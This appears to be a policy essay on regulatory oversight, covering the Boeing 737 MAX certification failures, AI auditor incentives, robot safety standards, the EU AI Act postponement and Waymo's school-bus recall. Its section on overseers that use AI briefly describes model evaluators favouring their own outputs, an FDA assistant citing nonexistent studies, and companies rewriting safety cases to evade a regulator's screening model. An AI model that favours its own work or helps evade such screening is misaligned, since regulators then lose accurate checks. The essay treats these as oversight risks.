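Delegating certification work to manufacturers was meant for familiar, low-risk designs. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The tasks the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents for new flight-control software.

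### What the FAA did not know

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could activate it.

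Several people at Boeing saw signs of trouble:

- **2012:** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- **2013:** Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed.
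- **2015:** A representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS.
- **March 2016:** Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
- **2016:** A representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small changes, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

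On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

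Ignorance explains only part of what the FAA did. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency could have grounded the aircraft, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

### Whether delegation failed or was badly supervised

The representatives' position gives some support to the argument that delegation itself was at fault. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they complained about it. Several representatives noticed the right problems but raised them only with Boeing, their employer, and a larger FAA staff would not have helped if the information never left the company.

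Those who blame the supervision rather than delegation itself point out that aviation authorities around the world delegate, and that American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA had no sound way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its findings were often about paperwork. The FAA also made some wrong decisions itself. According to the House committee, FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own specialists about rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

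The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because regulators approved most of the aircraft in it before the 2005 system. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under that system, and regulators grounded both. But two aircraft are a small sample, and the House staff do not attribute every fault to delegation.

Bad supervision seems to explain more of what happened, but the 2005 system also made good supervision harder. Under the older system, company engineers also did the checking, but they answered to someone at the FAA. The worst feature of the 2005 system was that the checkers' findings went to the company, which had no duty to pass them on to the regulator. One FAA employee already compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons", and abolishing delegation would have left a few dozen officials to do the work of 1,500 people.

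### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now approves representatives individually, and they may speak to it directly. Managers who interfere with them face penalties. If these rules had applied in 2012, the simulator result would probably have reached the FAA.

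Official reviews suggest that supervision has improved less than the rules:

- Shortly before the law passed, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.
- In 2021 the inspector general found, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.
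- In February 2024 an expert panel that the new law required found that managers at Boeing could still retaliate against representatives, for instance through their pay.
- In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory, and listed the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing factor.
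- In April 2026 the inspector general examined an engine part that had twice filled a MAX with smoke. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* reports that the FAA board with the final say had not addressed all the concerns of the agency's own accident investigators.

The smoke case is not clear evidence of capture. The investigators wanted new take-off procedures, and their opponents reasonably argued that these could overload pilots. But when an agency's experts disagree, it still has to respond to the objections of those it overrules.

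In July, after an eight-month review, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Each certificate covers a single aircraft, so this is a smaller power than approving a design. The German trade site airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* that the inspector general has since opened an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other makers and their suppliers.

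### How many people the regulators have

Staff shortages at the FAA extend well beyond its oversight of Boeing. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that an audit published in February 2026 found a third of the posts vacant in the office that oversees United Airlines. Some inspectors lacked the training to know they could ask to see the airline's safety data. According to The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance*, managers also told inspectors to carry out some inspections by video, although agency policy was to postpone them.

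NHTSA, which handles recalls of self-driving cars, began 2025 with fewer than 800 employees and lost more than a quarter of them within months, largely through paid offers to leave. Dismissals that February heavily affected its small office for automated vehicles. Because NHTSA acts only after cars are on the road, it relies on staff like these to recognise software defects.

The same month, the FDA dismissed some of its medical-device reviewers, including specialists in AI, but soon asked many of them to return. In March 2025 the government announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 jobs, but said that device reviewers and inspectors would keep theirs. Device makers pay fees that fund part of the review work. The resulting conflict of interest is limited, because a maker owes the fee whatever the FDA decides and cannot take its device to a more lenient agency.

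The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had a little over 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents, appoint independent experts, and test a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

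Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release, so it sees only what developers agree to show it. A developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

### Who checks frontier AI

Governments that cannot hire enough specialists may rely on private auditors instead. California adopted two laws on such auditors in September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

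SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires everyone who audits AI for compliance with California law to register by 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months.

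| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What the checker can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | the developer, at market rates | the developer, from designated auditors | what the developer agrees to show | nothing |
| AB 1405 | normally the audited company | the audited company, from registered auditors | what the company agrees to show | nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | open to negotiation | the developer, unless a government takes over | potentially, unreleased models and internal tests | nothing, unless the developer or a law gives them a veto |
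| White House Accord | apparently the developer | apparently the developer | what the developer agrees to show | nothing enforceable |
| Hadfield and Clark | the developer, compulsorily | the developer, from licensed regulators | what the licence requires | whatever the government empowers it to stop |
| EU AI Office | mainly the public | the law | documents, the model, source code if needed | sale of the model in the EU |

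Neither Californian law requires a developer to have an audit, but SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives companies a reason to buy one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That could encourage careful audits, but it could also encourage companies to look for an auditor who will give them a favorable one.

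Developers' influence may start earlier, when the standards are written. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs those engineers for the same reason the FAA needed Boeing's.

California may go further. Days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to consider placing verification organizations inside frontier developers and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". He wanted recommendations by 16 November.

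Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators. Someone who works inside a company can notice a worrying test that no report mentions, an ability the FAA lacked at Boeing. But she may also become less independent if she makes friends there or hopes for a job. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each one can stay at the same site. Embedded evaluators would need a similar limit, and the right to report to someone outside the company without its permission.

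The voluntary White House Accord between President Trump and six technology companies is less demanding. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. A board committee may help if directors hear about problems that managers would rather hide, but directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and the public has no way to enforce the accord.

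### The auditor's next contract

SB 813 forbids an auditor to accept payment that depends on the result. It does not stop a developer from hiring someone else next year. Suppose an auditor expects $1 million a year in profit from a client for five years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. The report then costs the auditor

$$0.5 \times 5 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$2.5\text{ million}$$

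on average, even though every fee is fixed in advance. AB 1405's 12-month rule does not remove this pressure either. It covers people who move from the company to the auditor, but an auditor may also soften a report because she hopes to move the other way.

Good experimental evidence shows that this arrangement can be changed. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of these factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

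The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the safety of an AI model. California could still copy most of the design by charging developers a levy and assigning auditors itself. But very few organisations can audit a frontier model, and random assignment does little if there are only two or three to choose from.

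*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes relying on competition instead. Governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require every developer to hire one. Private regulators could pay well and change their methods quickly, so the proposal addresses competence better than most. Hadfield and Clark recognise that developers might choose the most lenient regulator, and expect governments to revoke the licences of regulators that miss their targets.

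That works only if the government can tell which regulators are failing. Suppose one oversees ten developers for five years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, 50 clean years are still compatible with a catastrophe rate of

$$\frac{3}{50} = 6\%$$

per developer per year. A lenient regulator could keep a perfect record for a long time. The government would have to test the regulators in other ways, for instance by giving each of them a model with a hidden flaw, and for that it needs experts of its own.

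### Overseers that use AI

AI could reduce the shortage of expertise. House staff investigating Boeing received about 600,000 pages of records. At two minutes a page, one person would need 20,000 hours, or about 11 working years, to read them. Within days, an AI model could search them for a record of a simulator test in which the pilot responded too slowly. It could also try thousands of ways to break a new model's safeguards, more than a small agency could try by hand.

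But software can search only the records the regulator has. The 10-second result was not in the FAA's files in 2016, so automated reading of those files would not have found it. AI cannot replace rights of access, but it makes them more valuable because an agency can finally use all the records it is entitled to demand.

Using AI to help with oversight can also create a new dependence, because the most capable models come from the companies that the AI Office and California's auditors are supposed to check. An auditor who uses a developer's model to assess another of its models may miss problems that both were trained to overlook. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models, even when people judged them equally good. Using models from several developers would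 help, though these may share some weaknesses too.

A more ordinary problem is that the AI tools overseers use make mistakes. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and the next month employees told CNN it had cited nonexistent studies. Reviewers save less time than their managers expect when they have to check every reference, but without those checks they may approve a device based on invented evidence.

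If a robot company can buy the model its regulator uses to screen applications, it can rewrite its safety case until the model no longer flags it. The regulator should therefore keep some of its checks secret and have inspectors read a random sample of the documents the model doesn't flag. But if they read 300 of these and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the rest may still contain a problem. In an archive the size of Boeing's, that would be 6,000 pages, and the simulator result could have been on one of them.

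## How far rules lag behind machines, and whether they can be written faster

Even a competent inspector needs rules that fit the machine. Many people claim that the rules lag behind, but few say by how much. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found a lag between advances in humanoid robots and the main safety standards. Such a review can show that experts see a lag, but it is a poor way to measure how long the lag is.

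### Three delays and how to time them

Liu proposes a way to time the lag by dividing it into three delays.

| Delay | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Observational lag | a new use begins to have effects | authorities have reliable information about them |
| Institutional lag | someone verifies a warning sign | an institution begins a substantive response |
| Distributive lag | wages, working hours or regional jobs measurably change | support reaches the people affected |

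The delays often follow one another, but Liu notes that one can occur without the others. For example, support for workers may arrive late even if the authorities saw the problem early. Liu does not measure the delays.

Two of the three delays can also describe safety failures such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, while distributive lag concerns incomes. A Boeing pilot found the flight-control fault "catastrophic" in a simulator in 2012, but the FAA apparently learned how dangerous it was only after the first crash, in October 2018. The observational lag was about six years.

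The length of the institutional lag depends on which response is counted. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. It grounded the aircraft 135 days after the crash, when a second one had already crashed. Liu counts only a response that can deal with the problem, which makes the lag 135 days. Grounding the aircraft sooner could have saved at most those four and a half months, while a duty to tell the FAA about the simulator test could have saved years.

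### The dates of robot standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2011 and the next in February 2025. That gap of nearly 14 years overstates the lag, because ISO issued a separate specification in 2016 for robots that work beside people. But the new edition excludes robots made before it came out (ISO, 2025), so a factory can keep older machines running for years without meeting it.

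Walking robots still have no finished safety standard of their own. A wheeled robot usually stays upright if its power fails, but a two-legged one may fall on somebody, so an emergency stop can cause an injury. When ISO proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, it acknowledged that no existing standard covered self-balancing robots in industry, although such robots were already in use.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 and allowed 36 months for it. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, calls this a fast schedule for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By June 2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation, but a wider vote was still to come. If the project stays on schedule, the standard will appear around May 2028, at least three years after the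 robots entered use.

Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO has yet to develop a second part, on installing the robots. Following the European version will give makers a legal presumption that they comply with EU law only once the EU cites that version in its Official Journal. A project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), links the European version to the EU's Machinery Regulation but shows no citation yet.

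A walking robot in a care home would probably fall under ISO's standard for service robots instead. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, reports that a new edition of that standard was awaiting final approval in September. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, probably before some of the standards that explain how these robots can comply with it are ready.

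China plans to write standards much faster. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft guideline from August calls for at least 100 by 2028. That is about one every nine days, even if the deadline is the end of 2028. Some would cover terminology and interfaces, which are probably easier to agree on than limits on how hard a falling robot may hit someone. The government also aims for the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots, so many of them may be at work before the standards are finished.

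### Why a doubling time cannot be set against a rule-making time

AI seems to be improving far faster than anyone can write standards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected an error that had inflated some recent results by up to 20%.

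If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 89 days, it would grow about 5,000-fold over the 36 months that ISO allowed for the walking-robot standard. If it doubled every 196 days, it would grow only about 48-fold. These projections differ by a factor of about 100, and neither shows how late the standard will be.

A doubling time measures how fast something grows, so it can't be compared directly with the 36 months it takes to write one document. Slow work can still finish in time if it starts early enough. Some rules, such as a limit on how hard a robot may strike a person, also stay useful however capable machines become.

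METR's tasks are mostly software work, and progress on them is weak evidence of whether a robot can walk down a wet corridor. Completing a task half the time is also far from good enough where errors have serious consequences. Liu adds that robots may spread more slowly than AI models improve, because buyers need capital, safety certification and time to reorganise their work.

It would make more sense to compare the time a rule takes with the growth in the number of machines in use. If $N_0$ machines are in use when work on a rule begins, and the number doubles every $d$ months, then after $r$ months there are

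$$N_0 \times 2^{r/d}.$$

Suppose 1,000 walking robots are at work when the drafting starts, and the number doubles every year. After 36 months there are 8,000, and if the standard applies only to robots made later, as the new ISO 10218 does, it covers none of them. Finishing a year earlier would cut the number left out to 4,000. If the number of robots doubled only every three years, finishing a year earlier would cut the number left out from 2,000 to about 1,600. Faster rule-making therefore helps most where machines are spreading quickly and new rules don't apply to machines already made.

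### Why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, including the human oversight required by Article 14, are written in general terms, and makers were expected to rely on technical standards to show that they comply. The standards were late, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties.

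| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| in listed uses, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | by 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

Legislators postponed the duties mainly because standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance. They concluded that keeping the original dates would raise costs sharply and put the rules' effective start at risk. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. This suggests that legislatures can act quickly, at least when postponing rules.

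The new law changes which rules apply to machinery, as well as the dates. Without it, the maker of a machine with a safety-related AI system would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The law removes the AI Act's technical duties for machines and orders the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. A care home's tray robot will therefore probably come under the Machinery Regulation, while a surgical robot, which is a medical device, stays under the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows workplace risks, concludes that the law aims to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

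Supporters can call this order sensible, since a duty does little good if nobody can check whether a maker has met it. Other safety law also covers machines in the meantime. The Machinery Directive applies until January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, which deals with software, autonomy and cybersecurity, replaces it. EUROGIP points out that the Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full even though no AI standards exist under it yet.

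Critics can answer that legislators described a gap in protection. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that it covers risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and that it adds to product law without duplicating it. If so, product law alone leaves some of those risks uncovered for another year.

The gap can also last much longer than the postponement. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Suppose a company launches a surgical robot in July 2028 and sells 200 a year to private hospitals for eight years. It would sell nearly all 1,600 after the new date, and none would have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although medical-device law would still apply. The company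 would also have a reason to avoid improving the design, because a significant change would end the exemption.

The postponement seems defensible, because a certificate based on weak evidence can be worse than none. The open-ended exemption is much harder to defend. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if already on the market, and legislators could have set a similar deadline for other systems.

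### What developers of patient-monitoring systems document

Another way to look for a lag is to check whether new systems come with any governance. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a forthcoming review, covers 93 systems that monitor patients remotely or support them at home. It grades each system by how closely its decisions led to action, and records whether the paper about it described any governance, such as human approval, an override or an audit trail.

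| Level | What the system does | Systems | No governance found, or too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | collects data, passes it on or makes predictions | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| A1 | analyses, alerts or recommends, while people decide what to do | 67 | 20 (29.9%) |
| A2 | prepares or triggers an action under human supervision | 14 | 1 (7.1%) |
| A3 | acts within set limits without immediate confirmation | 8 | 2 (25%) |

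The fall from 29.9% to 7.1% is only weak evidence that developers add governance as systems gain more power to act. The share rises again among systems that act without confirmation, and the numbers are so small that one more undocumented system at A2 would double its share. If there were no real difference between A1 and A2, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

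Documentation is weak evidence of governance. Ragusa and colleagues warn that an engineering paper may leave out safeguards that the system has, and they suggest that pilot studies may document more because ethics committees and hospitals ask for it. Documentation can also overstate governance, since a paper that describes a nurse approving each action counts as documenting governance even if she approves every action without reading it.

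Only four of the review's 93 systems had reached sustained use, all at A1. None of the 22 systems at A2 or A3 had got beyond a pilot. So governance may lag behind what prototypes can do but still keep up with the systems patients are exposed to. However, the review covers only published research, so it may miss products that companies sell without publishing a paper about them.

### Whether "lag" is the right diagnosis

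The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects that complaints about slow law mix up different problems. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she distinguishes four. A new technology may:

- create a harm that needs a new law
- make it unclear how an existing rule applies
- fall inside or outside a rule's wording for no good reason
- make a rule obsolete

Old laws may often need no change to cover new machines. Negligence law, for instance, covers injuries caused by a robot much as it covers injuries caused by a forklift.

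Her objection fits the EU case well. The AI Act was in force before most of the machines it anticipates were on sale, but a shortage of standards and working authorities held it up. Passing the law sooner would not have helped unless those had also come sooner. Legislators also rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because makers could not tell which AI systems it covered. Under the new text, software that only makes a robot's routes more efficient has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Makers may still find that hard to apply.

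The 14-year gap between editions of ISO 10218 is also weak evidence by itself that the 2011 edition had become obsolete. To show that, someone would have to identify a requirement that no longer protected workers or a hazard that the edition missed.

Bennett Moses's argument is harder to apply to walking robots. The problem is partly wording, since ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines and its industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around. But the robots were also at work before anyone had started on a standard for them, which is a lag in the ordinary sense. General law fills only part of the gap, because a court usually can't decide how much care a maker should have taken to stop its robot falling on people until one has fallen on someone.

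### Faster ways to make rules

Rules that require a result rather than a particular design need fewer revisions, but someone still has to work out how to test for the result. For example, legislators set the AI Act's goals in 2024, but in 2026 they had to postpone many of them because the standards were not ready. Such rules can therefore move the delay from the legislature to a standards committee. In the meantime, a large company can afford to devise its own proof of safety, but a small one may have to wait.

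Planned revision commits an agency to reconsider a rule at set times and to gather new evidence first. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that few American health, safety and environmental programmes did both. Setting a review date achieves little by itself, because a review can end with no change, even at ISO, which according to Franklin reviews its standards at least every five years. Revising a rule can also disrupt other rules, as revising the American ozone limit did.

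An agency could instead reopen a rule when a chosen measure reaches a set level. Liu suggests, with illustrative numbers, reviewing a warehouse if its robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. A safety trigger might be the number of times robots touch people per 1,000 hours. Using triggers could be much quicker than waiting for a scheduled review, but it depends on honest reporting, and Liu acknowledges that companies may manipulate the figures.

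In the EU, legislators can also let the Commission change technical details through "delegated acts", which avoid a full legislative process. The Commission's AI requirements for machinery will become law this way unless the Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. Both can reject the text but not amend it. Makers have to design robots now for requirements that nobody has seen, because the Commission still has to write them, and it faces the same shortage of finished standards that delayed the AI Act.

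Regulatory sandboxes let a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and under an agreed plan. The regulator can see how the product behaves before finalizing the rules for it. But sandboxes take up staff time, increase the risk of regulatory capture and may expose patients or residents to danger.

The new EU law allows the AI Office to run a sandbox and gives smaller companies priority access to it. It also lets makers of more kinds of products test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox. But for machinery, the AI Act's sandbox provisions apply only once the Commission has added the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Robot makers therefore apparently cannot use sandboxes while the Commission is still deciding what to require, which is when sandboxes would be most useful. Member states can allow real-world tests of machines before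 then, but they must first set out safeguards for the tests and notify the Commission of them.

Soft law, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, is the quickest option because no legislature has to pass it. Gary Marchant argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) that governments should not wait for legislation when a technology changes fast. He and a colleague studied 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing them. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

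Marchant thinks soft law works better when someone with power over a company or profession enforces it indirectly. Leading scientific journals, for example, publish stem-cell research only if the scientists have followed agreed standards. If a company ignores a guideline, insurers can refuse to cover it and customers can refuse to buy from it. A hospital group that orders 500 robots could probably insist that they meet a voluntary standard, but a care home that wants one robot has much less bargaining power.

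## Whether failures are reported and corrected

Standards, permits and recalls are based on what people know about how machines fail. That knowledge has to pass through several steps to reach the people who can act on it, and any step can go wrong.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | someone notices the failure | a nurse assumes that a wrong dose on the screen was the doctor's decision |
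| Report | that person tells someone who can act | a manager worries about bad publicity and says nothing |
| Investigate | someone finds the cause | the robot has already overwritten its logs |
| Fix | the maker removes the cause | the maker adds a warning to the manual instead |
| Check the fix | someone confirms that the failures have stopped | everyone assumes that the update worked |
| Share | other users and makers learn about it | a legal settlement forbids the family to talk |

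If each of the six steps needed to turn a failure into a shared lesson works 90% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of failures lead to one. If a hospital detects one software error in ten, at most 10% of its errors can lead to a shared lesson, however well the other five steps work. A check that wrongly shows a fault is fixed can also make things worse, because staff drop their precautions once they believe the fault is gone.

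### Why aviation is the model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the FAA funds it. NASA collects the reports because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

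The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and cannot fine anybody, investigates accidents to find the probable cause and recommend changes. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, so someone else has to decide what the vehicles may do in the meantime.

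Other fields lack several of the conditions that make this work:

- An air crash is hard to miss, but a patient harmed by a wrong dose may seem to have died of her illness.
- Pilots risk their own lives and have licences to lose, so they have good reasons to report. A driverless car has no pilot, and its maker usually holds most of the records.
- Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders. Few robots have anything comparable.
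- Nobody has the NTSB's role for software agents.

Even aviation's reporting system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, because the people who had seen the fault in a simulator worked for Boeing and did not tell the FAA.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The opening file, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one report and none from Waymo. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, and the car had not hit anyone. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

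NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that were waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. Every affected car had a fix by 17 November, eight weeks after that first detection, which is quick for a fault of this kind.

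Austin's school district had better evidence than NHTSA because its buses had cameras that filmed passing cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. Some cars did not get the fix until 17 November, so these five violations do not prove that it failed.

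The district told Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), although it restricted freeway driving the following year while it worked on a different fault.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after all of them had received the new software. The filing put the fault and the date of the fix on the public record, so outsiders could check whether incidents continued after the fix. Recalls of ordinary cars, by contrast, leave many vehicles unrepaired because their owners never bring them in.

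The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January, including one that followed a remote worker's wrong answer. The NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its existing investigation.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but it can lead NHTSA to demand another recall. Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

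### Whether the fix worked

The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's later incidents cover 35 school weeks, and the fix prevented 70% of violations, then for every 9 incidents before it there would be

$$35 \times 0.3 = 10.5$$

afterwards. Most of the incidents would follow a fix that had worked fairly well. If the number of cars grew, the later share would be higher still.

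Austin's figures show little evidence of such a large early improvement. The district counted five further violations in the eight weeks after its letter. If holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the rate was one violation per school week, down from 1.5 before the letter. A drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

Waymo's statement about citations is stronger evidence, if it is complete. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so one violation a week would have meant about 20 in total. Having none would be almost impossible unless the cars had improved or someone had stopped recording violations or issuing citations. But an improvement that began in spring probably came from something later than the November fix. If so, children were exposed to the problem for about four months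 after Waymo said it had finished the remedy.

The fix may also have solved only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, but by 5 December the two districts had counted 26 violations, 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. More than half of the violations were therefore not among the citations Waymo linked to the fault, and some may have had another cause. A regulator checking a fix should count every illegal pass, whatever its cause, because any of them could endanger a child crossing the road, although an engineer may reasonably close the case once the original cause is gone.

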